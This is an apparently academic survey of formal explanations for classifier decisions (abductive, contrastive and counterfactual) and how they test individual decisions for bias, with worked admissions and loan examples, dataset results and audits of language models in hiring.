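When a feature has three or more values, changing it to the wrong value may not alter the decision. Darwiche and Ji describe an applicant with an SAT score (a US admissions test) below 1450, a medium GPA, a failed essay and a failed interview. The classifier rejects the applicant, and one contrastive explanation is {GPA, essay}. The classifier would admit the applicant if the GPA were high and the essay passed. If the GPA were low instead, it would still reject the applicant, but on different grounds, because the unchanged SAT score and failed interview do not guarantee rejection by themselves.

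Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, propose a more informative kind of explanation. Their example is Susan, a patient who is at least 55, has blood type A and is overweight. A classifier judges her susceptible to a disease. One contrastive explanation is {weight, blood type}, and there are six ways to change both features. Only three of them alter the decision:

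| New blood type | Underweight | Normal weight |
|---|---|---|
| B | susceptible | susceptible |
| AB | susceptible | not susceptible |
| O | not susceptible | not susceptible |

A general necessary reason is a condition that the instance satisfies and that alters the decision if violated in any way. For Susan, one such condition is "has blood type A, B or AB, or is overweight". Violating it means having type O and not being overweight, which covers the bottom row of the table. Another is "has blood type A or B, or is not of normal weight". Violating it means having type AB or O and being of normal weight. Together, the two conditions cover all three changes that alter the decision.

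The ordinary explanations can also hide differences between classifiers, because they list features without the new values that would change the decision. Ji and Darwiche describe a second classifier that makes the same decision on Susan, with the same abductive and contrastive explanations. To change its decision, she would have to become underweight and have blood type B or AB. A normal weight and type O would change the first classifier's decision but not the second's.

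### Enumerating both kinds of explanation

Ignatiev and colleagues used the duality to build what they describe as the first algorithm for listing all the abductive explanations of a decision. It finds the contrastive ones along the way:

1. Propose a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations found so far, avoiding any set that contains an abductive explanation already on the list.
2. Ask a solver whether the instance's values for the proposed features guarantee the decision.
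3. If they do, record the proposal as an abductive explanation. If they do not, the solver returns an instance with a different decision. Reduce the features on which it differs from the original to a contrastive explanation, and record that.
4. Repeat until there is nothing left to propose.

For Bob, the algorithm first proposes the empty set, because there are no sets to hit yet. This does not guarantee admission, and the solver might return Nancy, who differs from Bob in sex and hometown, which gives {M, R}. The algorithm could propose {M} next. Being male does not guarantee admission either, and the solver might return a copy of Bob with a poor GPA, which gives {G}. The algorithm then proposes {G, M} and {G, R}, which both guarantee admission, and stops.

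A failed proposal always leads to a new contrastive explanation. The solver returns an instance that agrees with the original on every proposed feature, so the resulting explanation contains none of them. It cannot already be on the list, because every contrastive explanation there contains at least one proposed feature.

The researchers ran the algorithm on six public datasets. For each, they trained a classifier with XGBoost, a program that adds up the scores of many small decision trees. They used 50 trees per class, each at most three questions deep, and listed every explanation for every instance.

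| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Instances | Abductive explanations per instance | Contrastive explanations per instance | Seconds per instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | income above $50,000 | 5,579 | 9.4 | 11.9 | 1.4 |
| Lending | whether a loan will turn out bad | 4,414 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Recidivism | reoffending after release from prison | 3,696 | 16.4 | 21.1 | 1.0 |
| Compas | reoffending by criminal defendants | 778 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
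| German | good or bad credit risk | 1,000 | 59.2 | 66.8 | 16.9 |
| Spambase | whether an email is spam | 2,344 | 8.1 | 10.6 | 2.9 |

The last three columns are averages. Complete lists were practical for these classifiers, although the slowest instance in the German data took 193 seconds. The models were fairly small, and the researchers cut the Spambase data to ten words per email to keep the task manageable.

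In the German data, a decision has about 59 abductive explanations on average. If an applicant receives only one and it omits sex, many of the others could still include it.

Contrastive explanations were more numerous than abductive ones on all six datasets, but shorter. They contained 1.4 to 3.6 features on average, depending on the dataset, compared with 1.9 to 7.5 for abductive explanations. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that people may prefer contrastive explanations because they are shorter.

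The difference in numbers does not hold in general. Darwiche and Ji found a similar pattern with a decision tree for the Adult data, where decisions had on average 2.8 abductive and 5.6 contrastive explanations. But on a dataset of handwritten digits with far more features, the averages were 1,833.3 abductive and 103.9 contrastive. The abductive average leaves out 622 of the 1,000 test images, because listing their abductive explanations exceeded the 60-second limit.

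A decision can have far more abductive explanations than contrastive ones because the number of hitting sets can grow quickly. If a decision has ten contrastive explanations of two features each, and no two share a feature, then each abductive explanation contains one feature from each pair, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 abductive explanations. Darwiche and Ji proved that, in a decision tree, the number of contrastive explanations cannot exceed the number of leaves that give a different decision, but this limit does not apply to abductive explanations.

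Even a partial list of contrastive explanations can reveal a flaw in a classifier. Ignatiev and colleagues trained one to distinguish real images of handwritten digits from fakes made by a neural network, with about 80% accuracy on new images. For a real image of a 6, they listed the contrastive explanations in order of size, starting with single pixels whose change was enough to make the classifier call the image a fake. Many of these pixels were at the edge of the image, away from the digit, and they overlapped with the pixels ranked as important by SHAP, a popular method for scoring features. Real images rarely have grey pixels at the edges, but the neural network tended to leave a few in its fakes, and the classifier had learned to treat them as a sign of a fake.

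## Counterfactual explanations, for one person and across groups

A contrastive explanation lists features to change but not their new values, so a loan applicant who is told only "income" does not learn how much income would be enough. A counterfactual explanation gives a complete alternative instance that gets a different decision, such as the same applicant with an income of $45,000.

### The closest case with a different outcome

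Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions without describing how the system works inside. A person learns that certain values led to the score, and that certain other values would have led to a different one if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the values change as little as possible. For a person x and a desired score y′, the method looks for the instance x′ that solves:

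arg min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the alternative instance, so the term with λ penalises missing the desired score, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the two instances. In practice, the researchers raise the weight λ in steps until f(x′) is close enough to y′. They suggest this distance as a starting point:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

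MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median gap between people's values and the middle value. Dividing by it makes a change count less in a feature that varies a lot. Adding absolute rather than squared differences tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the result easier to understand.

They tried the method on a small neural network that predicts first-year law school grades from race, earlier GPA and entrance exam (LSAT) score. Classifiers trained on this dataset tend to be biased against Black students. The table shows the changes that would have given each of five students an average prediction, which is 0 on the network's scale.

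| Student | Race | GPA | LSAT | Prediction | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | white | 3.1 | 39.0 | 0.17 | LSAT 34.0 |
| 2 | white | 3.7 | 48.0 | 0.54 | LSAT 32.4 |
| 3 | Black | 3.3 | 28.0 | −0.77 | LSAT 33.5 and white |
| 4 | Black | 2.4 | 28.5 | −0.83 | LSAT 35.8 and white |
| 5 | white | 2.7 | 18.3 | −0.57 | LSAT 34.9 |

The counterfactuals for students 3 and 4 are evidence of bias. A Black student with student 3's GPA and an LSAT score of 33.5 would be closer to student 3 than the white student in the counterfactual is. If the network gave that Black student an average prediction, the search should have returned that student instead. So if the search found the closest instance, the network must give different predictions to two students who differ only in race.

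The counterfactuals for the three white students do not mention race, although they come from the same network. Wachter and colleagues warn against treating a counterfactual that leaves a protected feature unchanged as evidence that the feature was irrelevant, because each counterfactual describes only some of the ways the decision depends on the facts. They expect large-scale statistical analysis to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions do.

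### Counterfactuals and contrastive explanations

The features that a counterfactual changes always include a contrastive explanation. Changing them alters the decision, so they form at least a weak contrastive explanation, and every weak one contains a minimal one. For example, the college would reject Bob if he had a poor GPA and a pass in the exam, so this version of Bob is a counterfactual. It changes {G, E}, which contains the contrastive explanation {G}, since changing his GPA alone would also lead to rejection.

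If distance is the number of features changed, the closest counterfactual changes as few features as possible, so those features form a contrastive explanation of the smallest possible size. With other distances, the closest counterfactual can change more features than necessary. Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income and savings add up to at least $100,000, and an applicant has $40,000 of each. Under squared distance, the closest counterfactual raises both by $10,000, although raising either one by $20,000 would be enough.

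*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) connects this picture to the philosophy of counterfactual statements. In the standard account, which goes back to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in all the closest possible worlds where A is true. For a classifier, the possible worlds are instances. A closest-world explanation is a formula that covers all the closest instances with a different decision. Nancy's is E ∨ M ∨ R, since any one of the three would get her in.

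Such explanations can be very long, so the researchers also define a shorter kind, the conjunctive counterfactual explanation. It consists of a set γ of features to change, an instance y that supplies their new values, and a set δ of features that must keep their old values. Together these must guarantee a different decision, where v is the original instance and c its decision:

for all instances x, if xᵢ = yᵢ for every i in γ and xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in δ, then κ(x) ≠ c

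All other features can take any value. For Nancy, one such explanation is "pass the exam and keep the good GPA", which gets her admitted regardless of her sex and hometown. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the minimal sets γ are exactly the contrastive explanations. Their definition adds the set δ.

That addition can expose bias that an ordinary counterfactual conceals. For example, a college rejects a man who has a poor GPA, did not pass the exam and does not come from a rich hometown. The closest counterfactual is "if you had a good GPA, you would get in". The conjunctive version is "if you had a good GPA and were still male, you would get in, whatever your exam result and hometown". The advice works only because he is a man, since a woman with the same record would need to pass the exam as well as have a good GPA.

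To find such an explanation, the algorithm first finds a contrastive explanation by deletion, together with an instance y that gets a different decision. It then runs the deletion algorithm on y, without testing the features in the contrastive explanation. δ consists of the remaining features that it cannot free. This works because the researchers proved that at least one abductive explanation of the decision on y contains the whole contrastive explanation.

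They tested it on 3,755 predictions from 21 public datasets. For XGBoost models, one explanation took 2.1 seconds on average and changed 1.97 features. DiCE and Growing Spheres, two programs that return a single counterfactual instance, changed 2.31 and 3.51 features. The method of Wachter and colleagues changed 20.59, but it minimises a different distance. Listing all the closest instances was much slower, and in 428 cases the program had not finished after five minutes. Among the finished cases, the median number of closest instances was 19 and the maximum was 17,697. Someone who receives one counterfactual is therefore often seeing one of many equally close ones.

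### Restricting the search to protected features

Bob's contrastive explanations are {G} and {M, R}. The counterfactual with the fewest changes is Bob with a poor GPA and everything else the same. Judging by this counterfactual alone, the college admitted Bob on merit. It omits {M, R}, which shows that he would also have lost his place if he were a woman from a poorer hometown. Listing all the closest instances would still omit {M, R}, because Bob has only one closest instance.

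A search for bias should therefore hold every unprotected feature fixed and let only the protected ones change. For Bob, this search returns Nancy. It must allow several protected features to change at once, since Bob would still get in if only his sex or only his hometown changed. If a solver covers every combination and finds no instance with a different decision, the decision is not biased. A program that tries only some combinations could miss such an instance, so finding none does not show that the decision is unbiased.

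*PreCoF* (Goethals, Martens and Calders, 2023) describes a tool called CERTIFAI, which checks whether a person's closest counterfactual gets closer when protected features are free to change along with the others. If it does, the person has grounds to complain. This test can miss bias. Nancy needs one change, a pass in the exam, when her sex and hometown are fixed, and she still needs one when they are free. By this test she has no grounds to complain, even though the college rejects her and would admit a man with her record.

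An unrestricted search can also make an unbiased decision look biased. For the woman with none of the four features, "a good GPA and male" is one of the three closest counterfactuals. This counterfactual mentions sex, but her own rejection is not biased, because a poor GPA guarantees rejection. It does show that the classifier is biased, since a good GPA would have got her in as a man but not as a woman.

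Goethals and colleagues also warn that a model's developer can often choose among many valid counterfactuals and return one that hides bias. Their search has no settings to adjust. It looks for counterfactuals that change only protected features, including combinations such as race and sex together, and counts how many people in each group have one.

### Counting counterfactuals by group

The count just described measures what the researchers call explicit bias. Their main measure, PreCoF, is for a model that does not receive the protected feature at all. The name is short for "predictive counterfactual fairness", but unlike the counterfactual fairness of Kusner and colleagues, it needs no causal model. For each remaining feature j and each group s, they calculate:

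CoF(j, s) = rejected members of s whose decision some change to j alone would reverse / all rejected members of s

PreCoF(j) = CoF(j, protected group) − CoF(j, other group)

A high value means that changing feature j alone would more often lead to a good outcome for members of the protected group than for others. The program tries the value at each decile of a numerical feature and up to ten of the most common values of a categorical feature.

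The worked example has five boys and five girls. A model predicts that a student will fail if the student goes to School 2 or has a low IQ. It predicts that four girls will fail, all of whom have a high IQ and go to School 2, so changing the school would change the prediction to a pass for every one of them. It also predicts that three boys will fail. One would pass with a change of school, another with a higher IQ, and the third only with both. PreCoF for school is therefore 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Hobby is more closely tied to sex than any other feature, but it scores 0 because the model does not use it.

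The researchers then trained random forests on five public datasets. The second column of the table gives the number of people in the test data for whom changing the protected feature alone would turn an unfavourable prediction into a favourable one. The last three columns show how many percentage points more often the advantaged group received the favourable prediction.

| Dataset | Reversals from the protected feature alone | Highest PreCoF | Gap with all features | Gap without the protected feature | Gap without either |
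|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 13 women, 1 man | marital status | 17.0 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| Catalonia (juvenile reoffending) | 7 foreigners, no locals | national group | 17.5 | 11.9 | 1.0 |
| Crime and Communities (violent areas) | none | share of children born to never-married parents | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Student Performance | 3 boys, no girls | school | 4.3 | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| Law Admission (passing the bar) | 45 non-white, 3 white | LSAT score | 15.9 | 14.3 | 7.5 |

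The 11.9 for Catalonia may be a misprint, because the rates behind it, 81.2% and 75.2%, differ by only 6 points.

The student data show why both measures are useful. When the model's inputs included each student's sex, it made explicitly biased predictions against three boys. Without that information, its predictions became worse for girls, although the girls had higher average grades (12.25 against 11.41). More of the girls went to the school with lower grades, which made their predictions worse. The researchers leave it to policymakers to decide whether a school, a marriage or an LSAT score is a fair reason for a gap.

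PreCoF counts only changes to a single feature, which can make a group in a worse position look better off. The boy who needed both a new school and a higher IQ added nothing to any feature's count. In data on reoffending from the COMPAS system, every feature appeared more often in the counterfactuals of defendants who were not African American. This was because African American defendants with a bad prediction were further from a good one, so a single change was less often enough. The measure also needs large enough groups. The researchers left out the German Credit data because the test set had too few people with bad predictions.

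### How often a feature is decisive

Counting reversals treats a feature as something that can change on its own. Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, let the effects of a change spread to other features, and they measure how likely the decision is to change as a result. Their system, LEWIS, compares a value x of a feature X with a lower value x′. It calculates three scores for a group of people who share characteristics k, where o is the positive decision, o′ the negative one, and a subscript such as X←x means "if X were set to x":

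- necessity: Pr(o′ if X←x′ | x, o, k), the chance that people with value x and a positive decision would have got a negative one with value x′;
- sufficiency: Pr(o if X←x | x′, o′, k), the chance that people with value x′ and a negative decision would have got a positive one with value x;
- necessity and sufficiency: Pr(o if X←x, and o′ if X←x′ | k), the chance that the decision is positive with x and negative with x′.

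In the admissions example, suppose that all sixteen kinds of applicant are equally common and that no feature influences another. The college admits four kinds of men, and only one of those kinds would be rejected if female, so the necessity score for being male is 1/4. It rejects five kinds of women, and only Nancy's kind would be admitted if male, so the sufficiency score is 1/5. Sex decides the outcome for one of the eight combinations of the other features, so the combined score is 1/8. For a good GPA, the necessity score is 1 and the other two scores are both 7/8.

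These scores depend on who applies. If every applicant had passed the exam, all three scores for sex would be 0, although the classifier would still be biased. But the scores do give a sense of how often sex matters. An abductive explanation can prove that sex matters to some decision, but not whether it matters to one applicant in eight or one in a million.

Nobody can observe what the same person would have received with a different value, so LEWIS has to estimate the scores. It needs a causal diagram, which shows which features influence which, and it assumes that raising X never turns a positive decision into a negative one. If C is a set of features that accounts for the common causes of X and the model's other inputs, the combined score is:

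Σ over c of [Pr(o | x, c, k) − Pr(o | x′, c, k)] × Pr(c | k)

This compares approval rates for x and x′ among people with the same background c, then averages over the backgrounds. If raising X can sometimes hurt an applicant, the data give only upper and lower bounds.

Galhotra and colleagues applied LEWIS to the Adult, German Credit and COMPAS data, to a dataset on drug use, and to 10,000 synthetic credit records. In the COMPAS data, earlier crimes and juvenile crimes both had higher sufficiency scores for Black defendants than for white ones, meaning that an increase in either was more likely to worsen a Black defendant's risk score. In the German data, moving a checking account from overdrawn to more than 200 marks was more likely to reverse a rejection for older applicants than for younger ones, perhaps because younger applicants often lack a credit history.

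In the synthetic data, where the true scores were known, age and sex affected the credit score only through account status and savings. SHAP gave both features a score close to 0, while the LEWIS scores were close to the correct values. When the researchers broke the assumption that raising a feature never hurts, the estimates stayed within 5% of the truth as long as the violation was moderate (below 0.25 on their measure). A wrong causal diagram could also distort the scores. The researchers took most of their diagrams for the real datasets from earlier research, so the COMPAS result depends on the accuracy of its diagram.

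### The cost of recourse

The man with none of the other three features needs only a better GPA to get in, while a woman with the same record needs a better GPA and a pass in the exam. Several researchers treat such differences in effort as a form of unfairness in their own right. *Equalizing Recourse across Groups* (2019) defines the recourse of a rejected person x as the distance to the nearest accepted instance, where h is the classifier:

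r(x) = min d(x, x′) over all x′ with h(x′) = 1

A group's recourse is the average recourse of its rejected members, and the gap is the absolute difference between the two groups' averages. The paper proposes training the most accurate classifier whose gap stays below a chosen limit.

In the admissions example, let distance be the number of features changed, and let all sixteen kinds of applicant be equally common. The college rejects the four kinds of men with a poor GPA, and each needs one change. It rejects five kinds of women. Four need one change and one needs two. The average distance is 1 for rejected men and 1.2 for rejected women, so the gap is 0.2.

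*Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) criticises averaging cost over rejected people alone, because two groups can have the same average even though one is rejected, and so needs recourse, far more often. The paper instead averages the cost over the whole population. If accepted applicants count as 0, the average in the example is 4/8 = 0.5 for men and 6/8 = 0.75 for women, so women's cost is 50% higher than men's instead of 20%.

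The result also depends on who is included in the average. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) notes that this can be everyone with a negative decision or only those whose negative decision was a mistake. Researchers also disagree about which cost to equalise. According to *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), some compare the total cost for each group, while others compare only the extra cost of making the advice realistic and limiting it to a few features. A claim that recourse is equal therefore means little unless it specifies the distance used, who was included in the average and which cost was compared.

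### Changing only the name

Counterfactual tests are also possible when the input is text, such as a résumé, with no "race" feature to flip. An auditor can instead change a sign of race, usually the name, and leave every other word alone. Economists have long sent employers pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in this way. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives such pairs to language models.

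The researchers used 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and created four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers showed one candidate at a time to fourteen models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, and asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. They set the models to always choose the most likely answer, which is meant to remove randomness.

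GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. It answered yes for only the white candidate in 953 pairs and for only the Black candidate in 443. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results were no longer significant after correction for testing many models. In a similar test of sex, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

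Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but the older generation consists of one model. Every later model, including those with no significant gap, gave the two candidates different answers in at least 547 pairs, or 2.3% of the total. The gap is small because the differences favouring one group nearly cancel out those favouring the other. If race is the protected feature and the names signal nothing else, each of those pairs contains a biased decision, whichever candidate it favoured. However, some of these differences may have nothing to do with race, since the study did not test how often replacing one white name with another changes the answer.

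Another audit from the same year, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found no significant differences in 36 planned comparisons between groups, after correction. Vohra and Ravikiran made 40,726 requests to five models about hiring, lending and medical triage, using 12 basic profiles in each field and 40 names. Being first in a list of candidates improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, about as much as the largest effect of race. Both studies tested Qwen3.5-397B, which Gao and colleagues found favoured Black names by 1.04 points, so the results probably differ partly because of the studies' designs, and not only because of their choice of models.

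The way an audit presents candidates can also make the audit useless. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one profile with different names. When ties were allowed, the models ranked the copies equally every time. They did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked about the purpose of the request, the models usually identified it as a test of fairness. To get informative rankings, the researchers also had to vary the quality of the profiles and balance it across the names. Even then, a name is a weak signal of race and also suggests social class, and a model might react differently to dialect or a photograph.

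### Infeasible and unstable counterfactuals

Critics object that a counterfactual may describe someone who could not exist, and that a slightly different search would have produced a different counterfactual. The law school example has both problems. With ordinary squared distance, the first results gave some students a race of 0.3 or −0.4, on a scale where 0 means white and 1 means Black. Wachter and colleagues then forced race to be 0 or 1, but student 5 still needed a GPA of 8.4. For the same network, the weighted distance instead leaves that student's GPA at 2.7 and requires a much higher LSAT score.

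One response is to restrict the search to plausible instances, meaning those that resemble real data. Another is to account for causes, as LEWIS does. It looks for the changes that take the least effort among those whose sufficiency score is above a chosen level, so its advice allows for their effects on other features. In a test on 1,000 rejected applicants from the synthetic credit data, its advice always had at least the required 90% chance of success and took the least possible effort. But LEWIS depends on a causal diagram, and Wachter and colleagues decided against requiring one because accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public.

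Conjunctive counterfactual explanations deal with part of the instability because each covers a range of instances instead of one. The width of that range depends on the model. For the XGBoost models, an average of 58.3% of features could take any value without affecting the guarantee. For neural networks, the average was 22.2%, and 11.8% of the explanations covered only a single instance, even after the researchers adjusted the search to widen the range.

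Conditions that make counterfactuals more useful as advice can make them less useful for detecting bias. A program that returns only changes a person can act on will never report that a woman would have been accepted if she were a man. Requiring counterfactuals to be plausible can also hide bias. Goethals and colleagues imagine hiring data in which all the men are tall and all the women are short. A tall woman would not resemble anyone in the data, so this requirement would rule out the explanation that a woman would have got the job if she were taller, even if she was rejected because of her height.

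## Testing one decision for bias

We can test a decision for bias by changing only the protected features and checking whether the decision ever changes. We can also tell whether it is biased from a full list of its abductive explanations or a full list of its contrastive ones, and sometimes from a single explanation.

### Everyone with the same record

In symbols, the decision on an instance x is biased in Darwiche and Hirth's sense if the following holds, where x_N again stands for the values of the unprotected features in x:

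for some instance y, y_N = x_N and κ(y) ≠ κ(x)

Bob has a good GPA and did not pass the exam. Four kinds of applicant share that record:

| Applicant | Sex | Rich hometown | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | male | yes | admit |
| Scott | male | no | admit |
| Heather | female | yes | admit |
| Nancy | female | no | reject |

All four decisions are biased. Nancy's rejection shows that the other three applicants could have lost their places, and the admission of any one of them shows that Nancy could have had one. A decision can therefore be biased in this sense for a person as well as against them.

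By the same reasoning, if a group of instances have the same unprotected features, either all the decisions on them are biased or none are. In the admissions example, the biased decisions are those on applicants who have a good GPA but did not pass the exam (G ∧ ¬E), because the college rejects everyone without a good GPA and admits everyone with a good GPA who passed the exam. *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (2021) gives a general method for characterising all of a classifier's biased decisions in this way.

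### Two equivalent tests

Darwiche and Hirth proved that a decision is biased if and only if every one of its abductive explanations contains at least one protected feature. The proof has two parts:

- Suppose some abductive explanation contains no protected feature. Anyone who differs from the person only in protected features still has all the values in that explanation, and so gets the same decision. The decision is not biased.
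- Suppose the decision is not biased. Everyone with the same unprotected features then gets the same decision, so the set of all unprotected features is a weak abductive explanation. Removing whatever is unnecessary leaves an abductive explanation, and it contains no protected feature because the set we started from had none.

The explanations need not all contain the same protected feature. One of Bob's contains his sex and the other his hometown.

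The second test uses contrastive explanations. Liu and Lorini (2021) show in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* that a decision is biased if and only if at least one of its contrastive explanations consists only of protected features. If such an explanation exists, some change to protected features alone alters the decision. Conversely, if the decision is biased, the set of all protected features is a weak contrastive explanation, and every weak contrastive explanation contains a minimal one.

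Their example is Alice, an employed woman who rents a flat in the city centre and applies for a loan. The bank accepts applicants who are employed and are also either male or property owners, so it rejects her. The protected features are sex and living in the city centre. Alice's contrastive explanations are {sex} and {ownership}. The first shows that the decision is biased, as does her only abductive explanation, {sex, ownership}. Living in the centre is in neither kind of explanation because the bank's rule doesn't use it.

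Either test follows from the other by the duality between the two kinds of explanation:

1. Every abductive explanation contains a protected feature exactly when the set of protected features is a hitting set of the abductive explanations.
2. A set is a hitting set exactly when it contains a minimal hitting set.
3. The minimal hitting sets of the abductive explanations are the contrastive explanations.
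4. Every abductive explanation therefore contains a protected feature exactly when the set of protected features contains a contrastive explanation.

The table applies both tests to the three applicants.

| Applicant | Abductive explanations | Without a protected feature | Contrastive explanations | With only protected features | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | {G, M}, {G, R} | none | {G}, {M, R} | {M, R} | biased |
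| Lisa | {G, E}, {G, R} | {G, E} | {G}, {E, R} | none | not biased |
| Nancy | {E, M, R} | none | {E}, {M}, {R} | {M}, {R} | biased |

A decision can have too many abductive explanations to list, but the complete reason combines them all in one formula. Darwiche and Hirth test for bias by replacing every literal about an unprotected feature in the complete reason with "true". The decision is biased exactly when the resulting formula can still be false. Bob's complete reason, G ∧ (M ∨ R), becomes M ∨ R, which is false for a woman from a poorer hometown, so the decision about him is biased. Lisa's, G ∧ (E ∨ R), becomes "true", so her admission is not biased. If the classifier is available as a suitable type of circuit, the test takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, however many explanations there are.

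### Changing one protected feature at a time

Changing only Bob's sex gives Heather, and changing only his hometown gives Scott. The college admits both, so an auditor who changes one feature at a time misses the bias. The contrastive explanation {M, R} is minimal, so changing only one of its features cannot alter the decision.

With yes-or-no features, changing one protected feature at a time reveals bias only if some protected feature is a contrastive explanation by itself. This is true for Scott, Heather and Nancy but not for Bob, so the auditor would miss only Bob's biased decision. In general, someone with several interchangeable protected advantages can lose any one of them and keep the favourable decision.

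Trying every combination of two yes-or-no protected features means running the classifier on three altered instances. If the protected features were sex (two values), race (five) and age (two), there would be 2 × 5 × 2 − 1 = 19 altered instances.

Software can also search the combinations without listing them. *ReasonX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes a program that does this for decision trees. Users write conditions on the original instance and the alternative, so they can require the two to agree on every unprotected feature. For other classifiers, the program needs a decision tree that imitates the classifier, and a verdict about the tree applies to the classifier only if the two agree on the instances concerned.

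### A refusal with two sufficient grounds

Lisa's admission is not biased, yet one of the explanations for it contains her hometown. People disagree about whether such a decision is fair. Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate the problem in *Towards Formal Fairness in Machine Learning* with a bank that refuses a loan to anyone who is unemployed or a woman. The bank refuses an unemployed woman, who wants to know whether this is because she is a woman.

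Her refusal has two abductive explanations, {unemployed} and {woman}. It has one contrastive explanation, {employment, sex}, because she would get the loan only if she were both employed and a man.

Ignatiev and colleagues call an explanation fair if it contains no protected feature. A decision is existentially fair if at least one of its explanations is fair, and universally fair if all of them are. The bank's decision to refuse the woman is existentially fair but not universally fair. The table compares her with the other people the bank refuses.

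| Applicant | Abductive explanations of the refusal | Existentially fair | Universally fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed man | {unemployed} | yes | yes |
| Unemployed woman | {unemployed}, {woman} | yes | no |
| Employed woman | {woman} | no | no |

As long as every combination of feature values is possible, "existentially fair" means the same as "not biased", by Darwiche and Hirth's test. The bank can therefore defend itself with their definition. Its argument has three premises:

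1. A refusal discriminates against a woman only if the bank would have accepted a man who was otherwise identical.
2. The bank refuses everyone who is unemployed.
3. This woman is unemployed.

It follows that the bank would have refused an otherwise identical man, so the refusal did not discriminate against her.

The woman's argument has three premises too:

1. A refusal is fair only if no protected feature belongs to any minimal set of facts that guarantees it.
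2. The bank refuses every woman.
3. She is a woman.

It follows that her sex alone guaranteed the refusal, so the refusal was unfair.

Both arguments are valid, and nobody disputes the facts about the bank's rule or the applicant, so the disagreement is about the first premise of each. The bank assumes that fairness depends on whether the applicant's sex made a difference to the outcome, while she assumes that it depends on what the bank was prepared to treat as sufficient grounds.

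Her unemployment made no difference either, since the bank would have refused her as a woman even if she had been employed. If the bank argues that her sex was not a reason for the refusal because it would have refused her anyway, then by the same argument her unemployment was not a reason, and the refusal had no reason at all. The bank can reply that it is only denying discrimination and need not identify the cause, but then it cannot also claim that it refused her because of her unemployment rather than her sex. Lawyers face similar problems of causation when an employer or lender had two sufficient grounds for a decision.

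The bank's standard is also easy to exploit. A lender that wanted to exclude women could keep its rule against them and add broad neutral grounds for refusal, such as a high minimum income. The more women these grounds cover, the more refusals are existentially fair, even though the rule against women has not changed. If the woman in the example finds a job and applies again, the bank will refuse her again, but only the second refusal will count as biased.

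Her standard has a cost of its own, because it can condemn a decision that harmed nobody. Darwiche and Hirth describe a second college, where the only protected feature is a rich hometown. Its other features are a good GPA (G), a pass in the exam (E), being a first-time applicant (F) and work experience (W). It admits an applicant when this formula is true:

(E ∧ ((F ∧ (G ∨ W)) ∨ (¬F ∧ R))) ∨ (G ∧ R ∧ W)

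Robin and April both have all four unprotected features, and the college admits both. Robin comes from a rich hometown (R) and April does not. Robin's admission has five abductive explanations: {E, F, G}, {E, F, W}, {E, G, R}, {E, R, W} and {G, R, W}. Only the first two apply to April, because the other three include R. April's admission is therefore universally fair and Robin's is not. But Robin's hometown gave no advantage over April, so it is hard to say who was treated unfairly.

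Robin's case does reveal a fault in the college's rule, which would give applicants from rich hometowns an advantage in other cases. The same is true of the bank. The existential standard is the right one for deciding whether this woman would have got the loan as a man. But if the question is whether the bank's rule treats being a woman as grounds for refusal, her complaint is justified, and the bank's defence does not address it.

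Researchers have not settled on one standard. Cooper and Bousdira suggest judging a decision by whether it has a fair explanation, which favours the bank. But they also say the choice between existential and universal fairness for a classifier depends on the application.

### Choosing which explanation to disclose

If the bank has to give the woman an explanation, it can say that she is unemployed and that it refuses everyone who is unemployed. This is a correct abductive explanation, but it omits the rule against women. The bank can hide that rule by choosing which of two true explanations to disclose, without lying or altering its classifier.

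The order in which the deletion algorithm tests the features can determine this choice automatically. If the bank tests sex first, it gets {unemployed}, and if it tests employment first, it gets {woman}. Ignatiev and colleagues note that other researchers had already shown how explanations can be used to fake fairness, though they used statistical definitions.

By Darwiche and Hirth's test, one correct explanation without a protected feature proves that the decision is not biased, regardless of who chose the explanation or why. But it doesn't show whether the bank's other decisions are biased. When the same bank refuses an employed woman, every correct explanation includes a protected feature, so that refusal is biased.

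If an explanation contains a protected feature, the classifier makes a biased decision about at least one person. The decision being explained may still be unbiased, because it may have another explanation without protected features.

Testing the protected features first therefore works well for checking one decision, but poorly for auditing a lender. One run is enough to determine whether the decision is biased, because this order produces a fair explanation whenever one exists.

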